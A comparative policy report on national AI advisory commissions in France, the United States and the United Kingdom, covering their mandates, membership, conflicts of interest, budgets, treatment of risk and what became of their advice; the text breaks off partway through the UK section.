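# France's Artificial Intelligence Commission compared with national AI commissions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany

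## France's Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2023 to 2024

An advisory commission is a group of people appointed to study a question for the state and recommend what to do. It cannot make law or spend public money, so its recommendations take effect only if a government or parliament acts on them. A government can create a commission by announcement and a legislature can do so by resolution, while some commissions are created by law. The founding text sets the commission's task, called its mandate, and usually a deadline.

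Between 2018 and 2024, four countries sought advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from national commissions. The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence by law in 2018. In the same year the German parliament, the Bundestag, set up an Enquete-Kommission, a temporary study commission of members of parliament and outside experts. The British government had an AI Council from 2019 to 2023, and the French Prime Minister appointed an Artificial Intelligence Commission in September 2023. This report compares what the state told each body to do, who sat on it, how it treated safety and risk, and what became of its advice. The French commission comes first because the others are compared with it. It is also the only one that began work after ChatGPT brought generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, to a wide public in November 2022.

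### The mandate and the members

Élisabeth Borne, then Prime Minister, opened the commission's first meeting on 19 September 2023, when it was still called a committee on generative AI. Her office wrote in a press release, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023), that France needed more training, more investment in innovation, and rules suited to each sector to protect against abuses. The members had six months to make concrete proposals for adapting the 2018 national AI strategy. In their report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (French Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2024), they wrote that their mandate was to “help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution”. The only part of these terms that covers safety is the clause on rules. A commission asked to work out how its country can lead will give most of its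 report to that, so it would be unfair to read the report as an assessment of how dangerous AI is.

The Hôtel de Matignon also published the post that each of the fifteen held at the time.

| Member | Post in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist of innovation |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | President, Conseil national du numérique (national digital council) |
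| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director, Google |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor; expert on a culture ministry council |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer, Décathlon; co-chair of the OECD's AI expert group |
| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive, Dassault Systèmes |
| Luc Julia | Generative AI expert (no employer given) |
| Yann LeCun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist, Meta |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder, Mistral |
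| Cédric O | Consultant; former Secretary of State for digital affairs |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director, PRAIRIE (Paris AI research institute, Inria) |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary, CFDT Cadres (trade union) |
| Martin Tisné | Co-founder, Open Government Partnership |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

Four companies each had a senior person on the commission: two American technology companies, the French AI developer Mistral and the French software maker Dassault Systèmes. Organised labour had one seat, and no sitting member of parliament took part. Tisné, a commission member, also sat on the British AI Council.

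The members served in a personal capacity. They and fifteen rapporteurs met weekly, heard more than 600 people and collected 6,917 public responses through a consultation app. The Commission describes the outcome as a “majority consensus”, to which the members gave their general approval. It printed no dissenting opinion, so readers cannot tell who would have worded the passages on risk differently. This is a pity because the members included LeCun, for years one of the best-known sceptics of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

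### What the plan would cost

The co-chairs handed the report to the President in mid-March 2024, just inside the deadline. It contains 25 recommendations, nearly all with a price, and the prices are a better guide to its priorities than the text. They total about €27 billion over five years, slightly more than the €5 billion a year given in the summary. Aghion explained the scale of the request to members of parliament on 26 March, at a hearing of the parliamentary technology office (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). Until then, France had committed about €3 billion of public money to AI over eight years. The new plan would take 0.3% of public spending.

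Technological and industrial investment takes 45% of the total in the Commission's table. The largest single item is €7.7 billion for a European semiconductor industry suited to AI. Digital tools for public services come next with €5.5 billion, then €3.6 billion for investment in digital companies and business transformation, €3 billion for data in health care and €2.6 billion to spread AI tools through the economy. Another €1.2 billion would put AI into higher education courses and prepare school pupils for them. Recommendation 19, at just over €1 billion, is the “AI exception” for public research, an experiment that would free researchers from administrative constraints and raise their pay. (The English table repeats the title of recommendation 18 in its place.)

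Governance gets about 1% of the budget, or €320 million. Of this, €300 million goes to a diplomatic initiative on global governance, €15 million to the evaluation of AI systems and €5 million to the organisation of governance inside France. Evaluation therefore gets €3 million a year, or one euro in every 1,800 of the total budget. It could still be a priority, because writing standards costs far less than building chip factories, and the Commission expected much of the demand for testing to come from companies, which would have to comply with the European Union's AI Act and would want to reassure customers. Even so, €3 million a year pays for perhaps thirty specialists and leaves nothing for computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the role that the chapters on risk give to evaluation.

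### How the Commission treated risk

The Commission says people should not be afraid of AI, but it calls for vigilance. It sorts the dangers into three classes. Risks of imperfection arise because many systems work on probabilities and so make mistakes, such as inventing facts, leaking confidential information, or reproducing discrimination and stereotypes. Risks of malicious use cover cybercrime, disinformation, mass surveillance and weapons. Systemic risks affect society as a whole and are varied, including electricity consumption, disruption of the labour market and “critical emergent behavior”, a phrase the chapter does not explain.

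The Commission discusses existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control, under the systemic heading, but sets it aside. It argues that no AI yet surpasses human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threatens humanity as a whole, and that hypothetical prospects that may never materialise cannot be the “alpha and omega” of policy.

The first step proves less than it seems to, because a system could do enormous harm without outdoing people at everything. Great skill at breaking into computers might be enough. The second is a fair reply to anyone who wants extinction to displace every other concern, but few people ask for that. Neither step settles how much a state should spend on an uncertain and irreversible danger. The Commission proposes vigilance, meaning the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks,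 and the governance to respond to them.

The Commission explains why it thinks this is sufficient in its chapter on AI that is smarter than people. It accepts that machines will overtake humans in more and more areas, but expects the change to be gradual, over an uncertain period, with AI assistants supporting people in every task by the end of the decade. If change is gradual, a state that tests each new generation of systems will have a warning in time. The warning may come late or not at all if capabilities arrive in jumps, or if developers keep their strongest systems in-house for long, and the Commission does not work through either case. In its own dark scenario, information bubbles weaken democracy, workers find themselves out of place, and a few companies hold the technology and absorb most of the value. The scenario does not include humans losing control of the machines. When the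 Commission warns in its summary of “losing control of our future”, it means a France that depends on American and Chinese technology.

The Commission was much bolder on international governance. It counted some fifty existing international initiatives, none of which was binding or had the resources to govern anything. It proposed a World AI Organization, founded by treaty, with the power to set binding standards for AI systems and for how auditors examine them. The organisation would also assess the state of knowledge about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. States and inter-state bodies would hold half the seats, and the other half would go to individual representatives of research, companies, private bodies with a general-interest purpose, and territories. Because companies would then help set rules that bind them, the Commission suggested that a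 separate body with strong guarantees of impartiality set the auditing standards. It also proposed a fund for public-interest AI, separate from the organisation, with around €500 million a year. Large investors in computing power would set aside 1% of their computing power for developing countries.

In France, the Commission wanted public and private testing bodies and auditors independent of the suppliers, and it argued against a single French “AI Safety Office” to carry out the AI Act. It reasoned that an X-ray machine with AI inside is still a medical device, so the authority that knows medical devices should check it. It also argued that if one office took over all the work, the other regulators would never learn to deal with AI, though every sector will use it. This reasoning is persuasive for X-ray machines and recruitment software, but less so for general-purpose models. A model that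 can write malware, tutor children and summarise contracts belongs to no sector, and a regulator of medical devices or financial markets has little reason to find out whether it can attack a network. The Commission's remedy was technical capacity that all the authorities could share, so the €15 million matters here too.

### Two reassurances, tested in 2026

The Commission saw no sign that AI would permanently change the balance between cybercriminals and those who protect the public from them, provided that defenders could adopt the technology too. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), the British state's testing body for advanced AI, reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, the network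 had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The result does not refute the Commission, because a test without active defenders cannot show whether attackers or defenders would win. However, the Commission's claim now depends almost entirely on its condition that defenders can adopt AI too. They now have to use AI of similar strength, which a town hall or a small hospital may not manage.

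The Commission's judgement on weapons has held up less well. It wrote that generative AI did not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search would. It cited one study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which teams planned biological attacks with and without a language model and produced plans of similar quality. The study covered only the planning of biological attacks, so even in March 2024 it was too narrow to support a claim about producing all three kinds of weapon. The models it tested are also now several generations old. In May 2025, fourteen months after the report came out, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to people with basic technical training who wanted such weapons. This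 was a precaution, and Anthropic had not found that the model actually gave such help, but a leading developer was no longer giving the assurance that the Commission had given.

### The critique by Pause IA

Pause IA, a French group that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, objected that the Commission had no specialist in AI safety, that members had conflicts of interest, and that the report confused two open letters.

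The Commission's report confuses two public statements from spring 2023. The Commission describes a declaration that put the risk of extinction on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, which is the one-sentence statement released in May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. But footnote 9 cites “Pause Giant AI Experiments”, the Future of Life Institute's March letter, which called for a halt of at least six months in training the largest models. The mistake is minor, but it appears in the only chapter where the Commission discusses extinction, and people who had spent much time on the subject would probably have caught it. On the same page, the Commission cites a poll in which 68% of French respondents favoured a pause in AI development. It then discusses past fears of trains and electricity without asking whether a pause would be a good idea.

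The list of members also supports the criticism about expertise. Boujemaa, the digital trust officer of a sports retailer, had the job closest to safety. The Commission's own chart of its expertise has five headings, ranging from sovereignty and competitiveness to ethics, society and creation, and none of them is safety. Several members knew very well how the models work, but that is different from having studied how they might go badly wrong.

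Conflict of interest is harder to judge and varies by member. Mistral stood to gain from public investment in French AI companies, a tax credit for training models and a recommendation to promote European products. Meta, which was releasing its own models openly, could welcome the Commission's support for open AI. The report was less favorable to Google, which it names as one of three companies that dominate the cloud market and should face tougher competition policy. We can only guess whether employers' interests shaped the passages on extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, so working at an AI company does not determine a person's view of that risk.

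Pause IA's comparison with other documents is the weak part of its case. Most of the documents it chose were about risk, so a report on how France can lead in AI was bound to cover risk less fully. Its table also wrongly records that the report does not mention bias. The Commission lists discrimination and stereotypes among the risks of imperfection and returns to social bias in its chapter on evaluation.

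The co-chairs' parliamentary hearing took place before the critique came out, so it was not a reply to it. According to the OPECST record, Bouverot spoke of “reasoned optimism” and of societal and environmental risks, and recalled that people had noticed the dangers of social networks too late. Asked about faked videos, she pointed to watermarks, penalties for fraud and teaching children about AI from nursery school on. The members of parliament asked about jobs, fraud, cyberattacks on local councils and energy costs. Nobody raised extinction or the commission members' employers.

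### What became of the advice

At the OPECST hearing, the deputy Pierre Henriet asked who would steer the recommendations into practice. Bouverot responded by asking the parliamentarians whether the Commission could have a follow-up task, perhaps every six months. Senator Christine Lavarde, who co-chaired the hearing, answered that parliament's role included checking how laws are applied. She said the Commission was also welcome to take an interest in what happened to its report, but this gave its members no task, staff or access to figures.

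The Commission had asked for a new AI strategy by the end of June 2024. The President announced one in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l’IA* (2025) has headings on computing infrastructure, talent, AI in public services and helping the nation to master the technology, all of which the Commission had called for. Yet the Prime Minister's foreword opens with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model had startled the industry a few weeks earlier. Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, three members of parliament who reported on generative AI for the parliamentary technology office, made 18 recommendations of their own and aimed five of them at the summit. Because there were several influences, nobody can say how much of the new strategy came from the Commission.

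The Commission had proposed founding a World AI Organization at the summit, which Bouverot prepared as the President's special envoy, but no such organisation was created. Governments signed a non-binding declaration, though the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The summit did produce Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that started with about $400 million in commitments and had Tisné among its founders. It resembles the Commission's proposed fund, on a smaller scale. The part of the plan that would have placed obligations on AI developers was not carried out.

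The Commission's recommendation on evaluation fared somewhat better. Shortly before the summit, the government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a state unit of data experts, without creating a new legal body. This is close to the Commission's proposal for shared technical capacity with no single office in charge.

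France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, examined the whole AI strategy in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, published in November 2025. The state had planned to spend €1.1 billion from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it first announced, and the auditors attributed part of that reduction to pressure on public finances. By 30 June 2025 it had spent 35% of the €1.1 billion, or a little under €400 million. The Commission's plan came to more than €5 billion a year. The gap is very wide, even though the two sums do not measure quite the same thing. The government had announced this phase of the strategy in 2021, long before the Commission met, and the Commission's plan counted spending on hospitals, schools and ministries that may sit in other budgets.

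The Cour des comptes credits the strategy with real gains in research and generative AI. It counts more than 1,000 French AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021, and notes that France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in one international index within a year. It finds less progress on three subjects that the Commission had put near the centre of its plan. Help for ordinary companies that want to use AI stayed very modest, training had not caught up, and the use of AI in public administration was “very disappointing”.

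Before the Commission, France already had a first AI strategy, based on a 2018 report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani. The Cour des comptes' *Synthèse du Rapport public thématique* (2025) ranks his recommendations by how far the state took them up. The first phase of the strategy cost €1.3 billion and covered only part of what he had identified. Work began on research centres and computing power, but much of the work on training and on helping the sectors that AI would change most barely started.

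## The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 to 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) by law, and congressional leaders chose most of its members. The French commission, by contrast, had no formal tie to the parliament that would vote on its money. Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the annual defence policy act, established the NSCAI. President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics named Elise Stefanik, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind the provision.

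### Mandate, appointments and lifespan

Congress asked how the United States could advance AI to “comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States”. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report repeats the subjects Congress listed, which include competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, data standards, ethics and the risks of military use. The mandate therefore gave risk a firmer place than France's did, but this was mainly the risk of using AI for defence. Congress did not ask the commission about schools, hospitals or jobs except where they affected national strength.

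Congress filled twelve of the fifteen seats. In both the Senate and the House, the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees had two picks each, one for the chair and one for the ranking member, who leads the minority party's side. Republicans and Democrats in Congress thus chose six commissioners each, which made it hard for either party to dismiss the result as the other side's work. The Secretary of Defense appointed two members and the Secretary of Commerce one, as HSToday reported.

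The act set aside $10 million for the commission's first year, according to *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission* (Edwards, 2018). Government departments lent civilian and military staff, who worked under executive director Ylli Bajraktari. Congress first planned for the commission to close in October 2020, then extended it by a year in the next NDAA. The final report was due in March 2021, which left the commissioners seven months to press for their recommendations. Anne Bouverot asked French parliamentarians for a similar follow-up task but did not get one.

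### The members and their interests

| Member | Post at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive, Google |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle |
| Steve Chien | AI group supervisor, Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Mignon Clyburn | Open Society fellow; former communications regulator |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel (investor for the intelligence agencies) |
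| Ken Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University |
| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners (venture capital) |
| William Mark | Director of computing sciences, SRI International |
| Jason Matheny | Director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
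| Katharina McFarland | Consultant; former Assistant Secretary of Defense |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI |

No sitting lawmaker served on the commission. Senator Mark Warner nominated his colleague Martin Heinrich, then withdrew the nomination and appointed Darby instead, Inside Defense reported. One member, Matheny, had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction, a subject no member of the French commission had written about.

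Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sold cloud computing, each had a senior person on the commission. During its term, three of them competed for a single Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* called the commission "stacked with industry insiders". Moore of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Cloud companies had most to gain from these chapters, since chapter 2 covers the Pentagon's digital foundations and chapter 11 proposes a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing. VentureBeat named no other abstentions, although Amazon and Oracle had much the same interest as Google and Microsoft.

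Schmidt drew the most criticism. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made dozens of investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, but it found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule. Commissioners counted as federal employees, and Schmidt had filed a 38-page disclosure form with ethics officials. That form does not help readers of the final report judge which recommendations might have raised the value of his holdings.

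### The lawsuit over records and meetings

The commission worked almost entirely in private for its first year. It received more than 100 briefings and met five times as a full body between March 2019 and January 2020, without announcing the meetings in the official gazette or opening them to the public. By November 2019 the commissioners had agreed on seven principles, including that adopting AI for defence and security was “an urgent national imperative” (Breaking Defense, 2019).

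The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested records in February and September 2019 and then sued. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so it had to release existing records on request. The government replied that such an agency could not also fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. McFadden rejected this argument in June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He compared the commission to the two-faced god Janus because one law covered its past records and the other its future meetings. EPIC lost its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act because the commission did not have enough independent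 authority to be covered by it.

By the time it reported, the commission had held five public sessions, released more than 2,500 pages of material and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. In the preface, NSCAI presents this as evidence of its commitment to transparency but does not mention the court order. The parties settled the rest of the case in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

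### The final report

The commissioners approved the 756-page *Final Report* on 1 March 2021. The first of its two parts, “Defending America in the AI Era”, is about threats and the government's own use of AI. In the executive summary, the commissioners warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks, disinformation, drone swarms and missile attacks, and argued that people cannot defend against these without AI-enabled machines. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be “AI-ready” by 2025. They also wanted a round-the-clock centre to counter foreign disinformation and a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government.

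The second part, "Winning the Technology Competition", is about China, which the commission thought could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commission called for a Technology Competitiveness Council under the Vice President, easier immigration for skilled people, and export controls, coordinated with allies, on the machines that make advanced chips. It wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's.

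The commission described $40 billion for AI research and development as a “modest down payment”. It wanted non-defence research funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. It also wanted $8 billion a year for AI research at the Pentagon. The $40 billion is probably the sum of these two figures. The French plan, which covered far more than research, came to just over €5 billion a year.

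### What “justified confidence” required

NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* takes the term "justified confidence" from an engineering standard. Anyone who depends on a system needs grounds for trusting it, and the more they depend on it, the stronger those grounds must be. The commission argued that if AI systems fail unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. It therefore treated safety as a condition of adoption, and assumed that adoption was desirable.

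The commission recommended that before an agency fields a system, experts from several disciplines assess the risks, record how its makers trained and tested it, and design the surrounding system so that one failure does not spread. The agency should keep testing after deployment, since AI is often brittle near the limits of its abilities and those limits are hard to predict. It should also decide in advance which tasks belong to people and when control passes between person and machine, because people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. Each national security agency and each branch of the armed forces would have a full-time senior official for responsible AI, which only the Defense Department had at the time. The commission also called for audits, reviews of the riskiest systems, protected channels for staff who raise concerns, and appeals for people whom a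 system affects.

All of these duties fall on the government as a buyer and user of AI. The proposals in this chapter would not have required a company to test a model it sold only to the public. EPIC credited the commission with recommending risk assessments and an independent auditor elsewhere in the report, but objected that it proposed no binding limits on the use of AI. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union similarly told VentureBeat that the government should establish civil rights protections before agencies deploy these systems widely.

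### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission judged that such weapons can comply with the laws of war on two conditions: a human commander or operator must authorise their use, and their makers must have designed and tested them properly. Once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may carry out the remaining steps alone. How often it needs new authorisation depends on the setting. A weapon that operates for a long time in a city may need it more often than one under the sea. The commission opposed requiring human approval for every step, partly because commanders might then use cruder unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

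The commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons for three reasons. States had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would have to read the code inside other countries' weapons. Russia and China would probably sign a treaty without complying, so it would restrain only the countries that complied. The commission was open to limits on specific types of weapon if verification became possible, and it asked the Defense and Energy Departments to work on verification methods, such as tamper-proof records that inspectors could spot-check.

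The commission's argument about verification is strong, but its faith in American procedures is harder to accept because its own report undermines it. In chapter 4, the commission judges that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons. In chapter 7, it writes that traditional testing is not sufficient for AI and that “an entirely new type” is needed. Chapter 4 does refer to chapter 7 for improvements, but if the procedures still need a new kind of testing, they cannot yet ensure very much. The commission also leaves a gap on accountability. It explains in a footnote that the commander is clearly accountable when a well-tested weapon correctly does what the commander intended. For the difficult case, in which the weapon does something else, it refers only to the duty of states to test properly and to have rigorous procedures.

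Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks* criticises the same weakness. It argues that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable because the user does not choose the specific target, and that the commission could have said more about what this means for civilians. Three research and campaign groups, GCRI, FLI and CHAI, had asked for more before the report came out. Their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) warned of arms races and of “flash wars”, in which automated systems on two sides escalate faster than people can intervene. The groups wanted a presidential order on autonomous weapons and a State Department study of possible international rules, including a ban.

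Arms-control advocates had more success on escalation than on the ban. In November 2020, the Arms Control Association arranged a meeting between experts and commission representatives. The experts asked for human control over all nuclear decisions, automatic “tripwires” to stop machines from escalating without human approval, and talks with Russia and China. According to Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the report included all three requests in some form, but its text had “a distinct Cold War character”.

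### Nuclear launch and general AI

The commission wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. AI could still help with early warning and checking for false alarms. NSCAI accepted that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they would still be stabilising, since a country that trusts its rivals not to automate their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. This is hard to reconcile with its case against a weapons ban, which treated unverifiable promises from the same two countries as close to worthless. The most likely explanation is that the United States would not have had to give up anything it wanted under the nuclear pledge.

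The US government acted on this advice. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human “in the loop” for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision, although the commission had found Chinese representatives hesitant about such a commitment.

The commission said little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the January 2021 draft of the report, NSCAI wrote that breakthroughs were “decades away and in no way guaranteed”, but that the country should keep working towards them because the economic and security effects would be enormous. The passage treats AGI as a research goal and does not discuss whether people could control it. GCRI, FLI and CHAI had at least mentioned a mismatch between a system's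 objectives and human goals as one cause of dangerous failures. The American executive summary does not mention existential risk, which the French commission discussed but set aside three years later.

### From advice to law

The commission published its work in stages rather than waiting for its final report. It delivered an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and two quarterly memoranda in between. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), sent to Congress that March, included a table of costs and an appendix of draft legislative language that committee aides could use as a starting point.

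The people who received these drafts already knew the commission. Committee leaders had appointed most of its members, and its staff worked closely with theirs. Commissioners also testified before the House Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities, where James Langevin was now chair and Stefanik the ranking member. The last step was the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for six decades, so a modest clause in it can become law without a separate vote. The act for fiscal year 2021 became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto.

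In 2020 the commission proposed a steering committee on emerging technology so that the military and the intelligence agencies would plan together. It was to have three chairs: the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking official in national intelligence. In section 236 of the 2021 act, Congress allowed but did not require the Secretary of Defense to set up such a committee, and the members it named all came from the defence side. Two months later, the commission's final report again recommended a committee with three chairs.

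This makes any tally of the commission's successes uncertain. By some accounts, the 2021 act included 19 NSCAI recommendations. That is plausible, but it depends on whether a clause like section 236 counts, and the commission claims only "a number of our recommendations" in its preface. The claim that its work led to over 190 laws cannot be right, because the Congress that sat in 2021 and 2022 passed only about 360 laws on all subjects. If the figure has any basis, it is probably a count of recommendations or individual clauses.

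### What failed and what lasted

The most expensive and ambitious proposals did badly. Non-defence AI research funding was only a few billion dollars in 2025, far below the proposed $32 billion a year. No president created the Technology Competitiveness Council, and Congress did not pass the immigration reforms. In place of the proposed Digital Service Academy, Congress used the NDAA for fiscal year 2023 to create a “Cyber and Digital Service Academy”, which is a scholarship programme at existing universities. Recommendations that fitted within the Pentagon's existing structure were adopted much more readily than those that needed new institutions or large sums from other congressional committees.

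When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), and Bajraktari went with him to run it. SCSP publishes reports and memos on technology competition with China and holds a large AI exhibition in Washington. As a private body, it is not subject to either of the openness laws that EPIC had enforced against the commission. SCSP soon came to expect AGI much earlier than the commission, which had described it as “decades away”. Its *AGI Memo* (2025), published that January, predicted “the next level of AGI” within months. The memo uses a scale that grades AGI by level, so this was not a forecast of machines that outdo people at everything.

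The idea of a race with China has lasted best. In November 2024, another advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI as its first recommendation to Congress, MeriTalk reported. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, much as the NSCAI had urged, though it loosened the limits on some chips in 2025. Others in Washington had argued for the same controls, so the commission deserves only part of the credit. A shared computing resource for researchers, which the commission had promoted since 2020, began as a pilot in 2024, and the Trump administration backed it in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Congress also revived the idea of a steering committee in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which ordered the Pentagon to form one on the future of AI, including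 AGI, under two of the three chairs that the commission had wanted.

Testing has progressed more slowly. In April 2026 an advocacy group was still asking for military AI to be certified before the Pentagon buys it, with a standard document listing each system's known failures and appropriate uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators can do little about once a weapon is in the field. If that is right, how well a commander's authorisation, the first of the NSCAI's two conditions for autonomous weapons, protects civilians depends on how well the weapon was tested beforehand.

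## The UK AI Council, 2019 to 2023

The UK AI Council was a standing body that met every quarter and advised ministers and officials on whatever AI policy they were working on. Unlike the French commission and the NSCAI, it had no final report to deliver and no closing date. Because it had no statutory basis, ministers were able to close it in 2023 without asking Parliament.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, proposed an AI council in October 2017 in a review for the government. Ministers took up the idea in the AI Sector Deal of April 2018, a package of nearly £1 billion agreed with industry, and named the members in 2019.

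### Terms of reference

The UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* gave the council the task of putting the country “at the forefront” of AI, and the French commission later described its own task in similar terms. The secretaries of state for business and for digital affairs invited the chair, then chose the members with the chair. Members volunteered as individuals for terms of up to three years, and ministers expected nobody to serve more than two terms. The work took about two days a quarter, whereas the French commission met every week.

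Departments had to respond to any recommendation at the council's next meeting, though they could reject it. The French commission had no such right to a response. The council also relied heavily on the people it advised. The Office for AI, the unit in charge of AI policy, ran the council's secretariat and advised on its annual priorities.

The council focused mainly on public understanding of AI, skills, and safe, fair and legal ways of sharing data, according to the UK government's *AI Council*. The work on public understanding included “tackling negative perceptions” to increase business and public confidence in AI. The council was therefore partly a promoter of AI, which was awkward for a body that might also have to warn about it. In September 2021, officials also asked members to publicise a new law on investment and national security and gave them a toolkit of key messages and graphics,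 according to the minutes of the AI Council (2021).

### The members

ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* lists the first 22 members.

| Member | Post in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Tabitha Goldstaub (chair) | Co-founder, CognitionX |
| Alice Bentinck | Co-founder, Entrepreneur First |
| Chris Bishop | Director, Microsoft Research Cambridge |
| Pete Burnap | Professor, Cardiff University |
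| Ann Cairns | Executive vice chair, Mastercard |
| Paul Clarke | Chief technology officer, Ocado |
| Claire Craig | Chief science policy officer, Royal Society |
| Rachel Dunscombe | Chief executive, NHS Digital Academy |
| Wendy Hall | Professor, University of Southampton |
| Patricia Hodgson | Member, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| Nick Jennings | Vice-provost, Imperial College |
| Priya Lakhani | Founder, CENTURY Tech |
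| David Lane | Director, Edinburgh Centre for Robotics |
| Neil Lawrence | Professor, University of Sheffield; director of machine learning, Amazon |
| Máire O'Neill | Professor, Queen's University Belfast |
| Kriti Sharma | Founder, AI for Good |
| Adrian Smith | Chief executive, Alan Turing Institute |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder, DeepMind |
| Martin Tisné | Managing director, Luminate |
| Mark Walport | Chief executive, UK Research and Innovation |
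| Marc Warner | Chief executive, Faculty |
| Alice Webb | Director of children's and education, BBC |

About ten members came from business, and most of the rest came from universities, research bodies and the public sector. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's subsidiary DeepMind each had a senior person on the council. DeepMind kept its place after Suleyman left, when its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, joined. The membership list included no trade unionist and nobody who held a post in AI safety.

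Tisné, who ran the philanthropic foundation Luminate, is the only person who sat on both this council and the French commission. He attended the council's last meeting in June 2023, and the French commission opened three months later. His influence is easiest to see in the British work, where the council's most specific proposal for a new law cites his 2020 paper *The Data Delusion*.

### The Roadmap and the government's strategy

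The AI Council's *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 makes 16 recommendations, drawing on the views of the council's members and more than 100 other experts. Above all, the council wanted a national AI strategy with growing investment for a decade and beyond. It wanted the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to have secure long-term funding and a presence across the country. It saw enough demand for five to ten times as many postgraduate places as the 2017 review had proposed. It also suggested an online academy to teach the public about AI, and tax relief for companies that retrain staff.

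The council did not estimate the cost of these recommendations, whereas the French commission did so for nearly all of its own. As a result, if ministers welcomed a proposal but underfunded it, no one could calculate the shortfall.

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published that September, credited the council with a central role in gathering the evidence. Many of the measures the strategy offered in response were already under way.

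| What the council asked for | What the strategy contained | New or already under way |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI strategy | A ten-year strategy | New |
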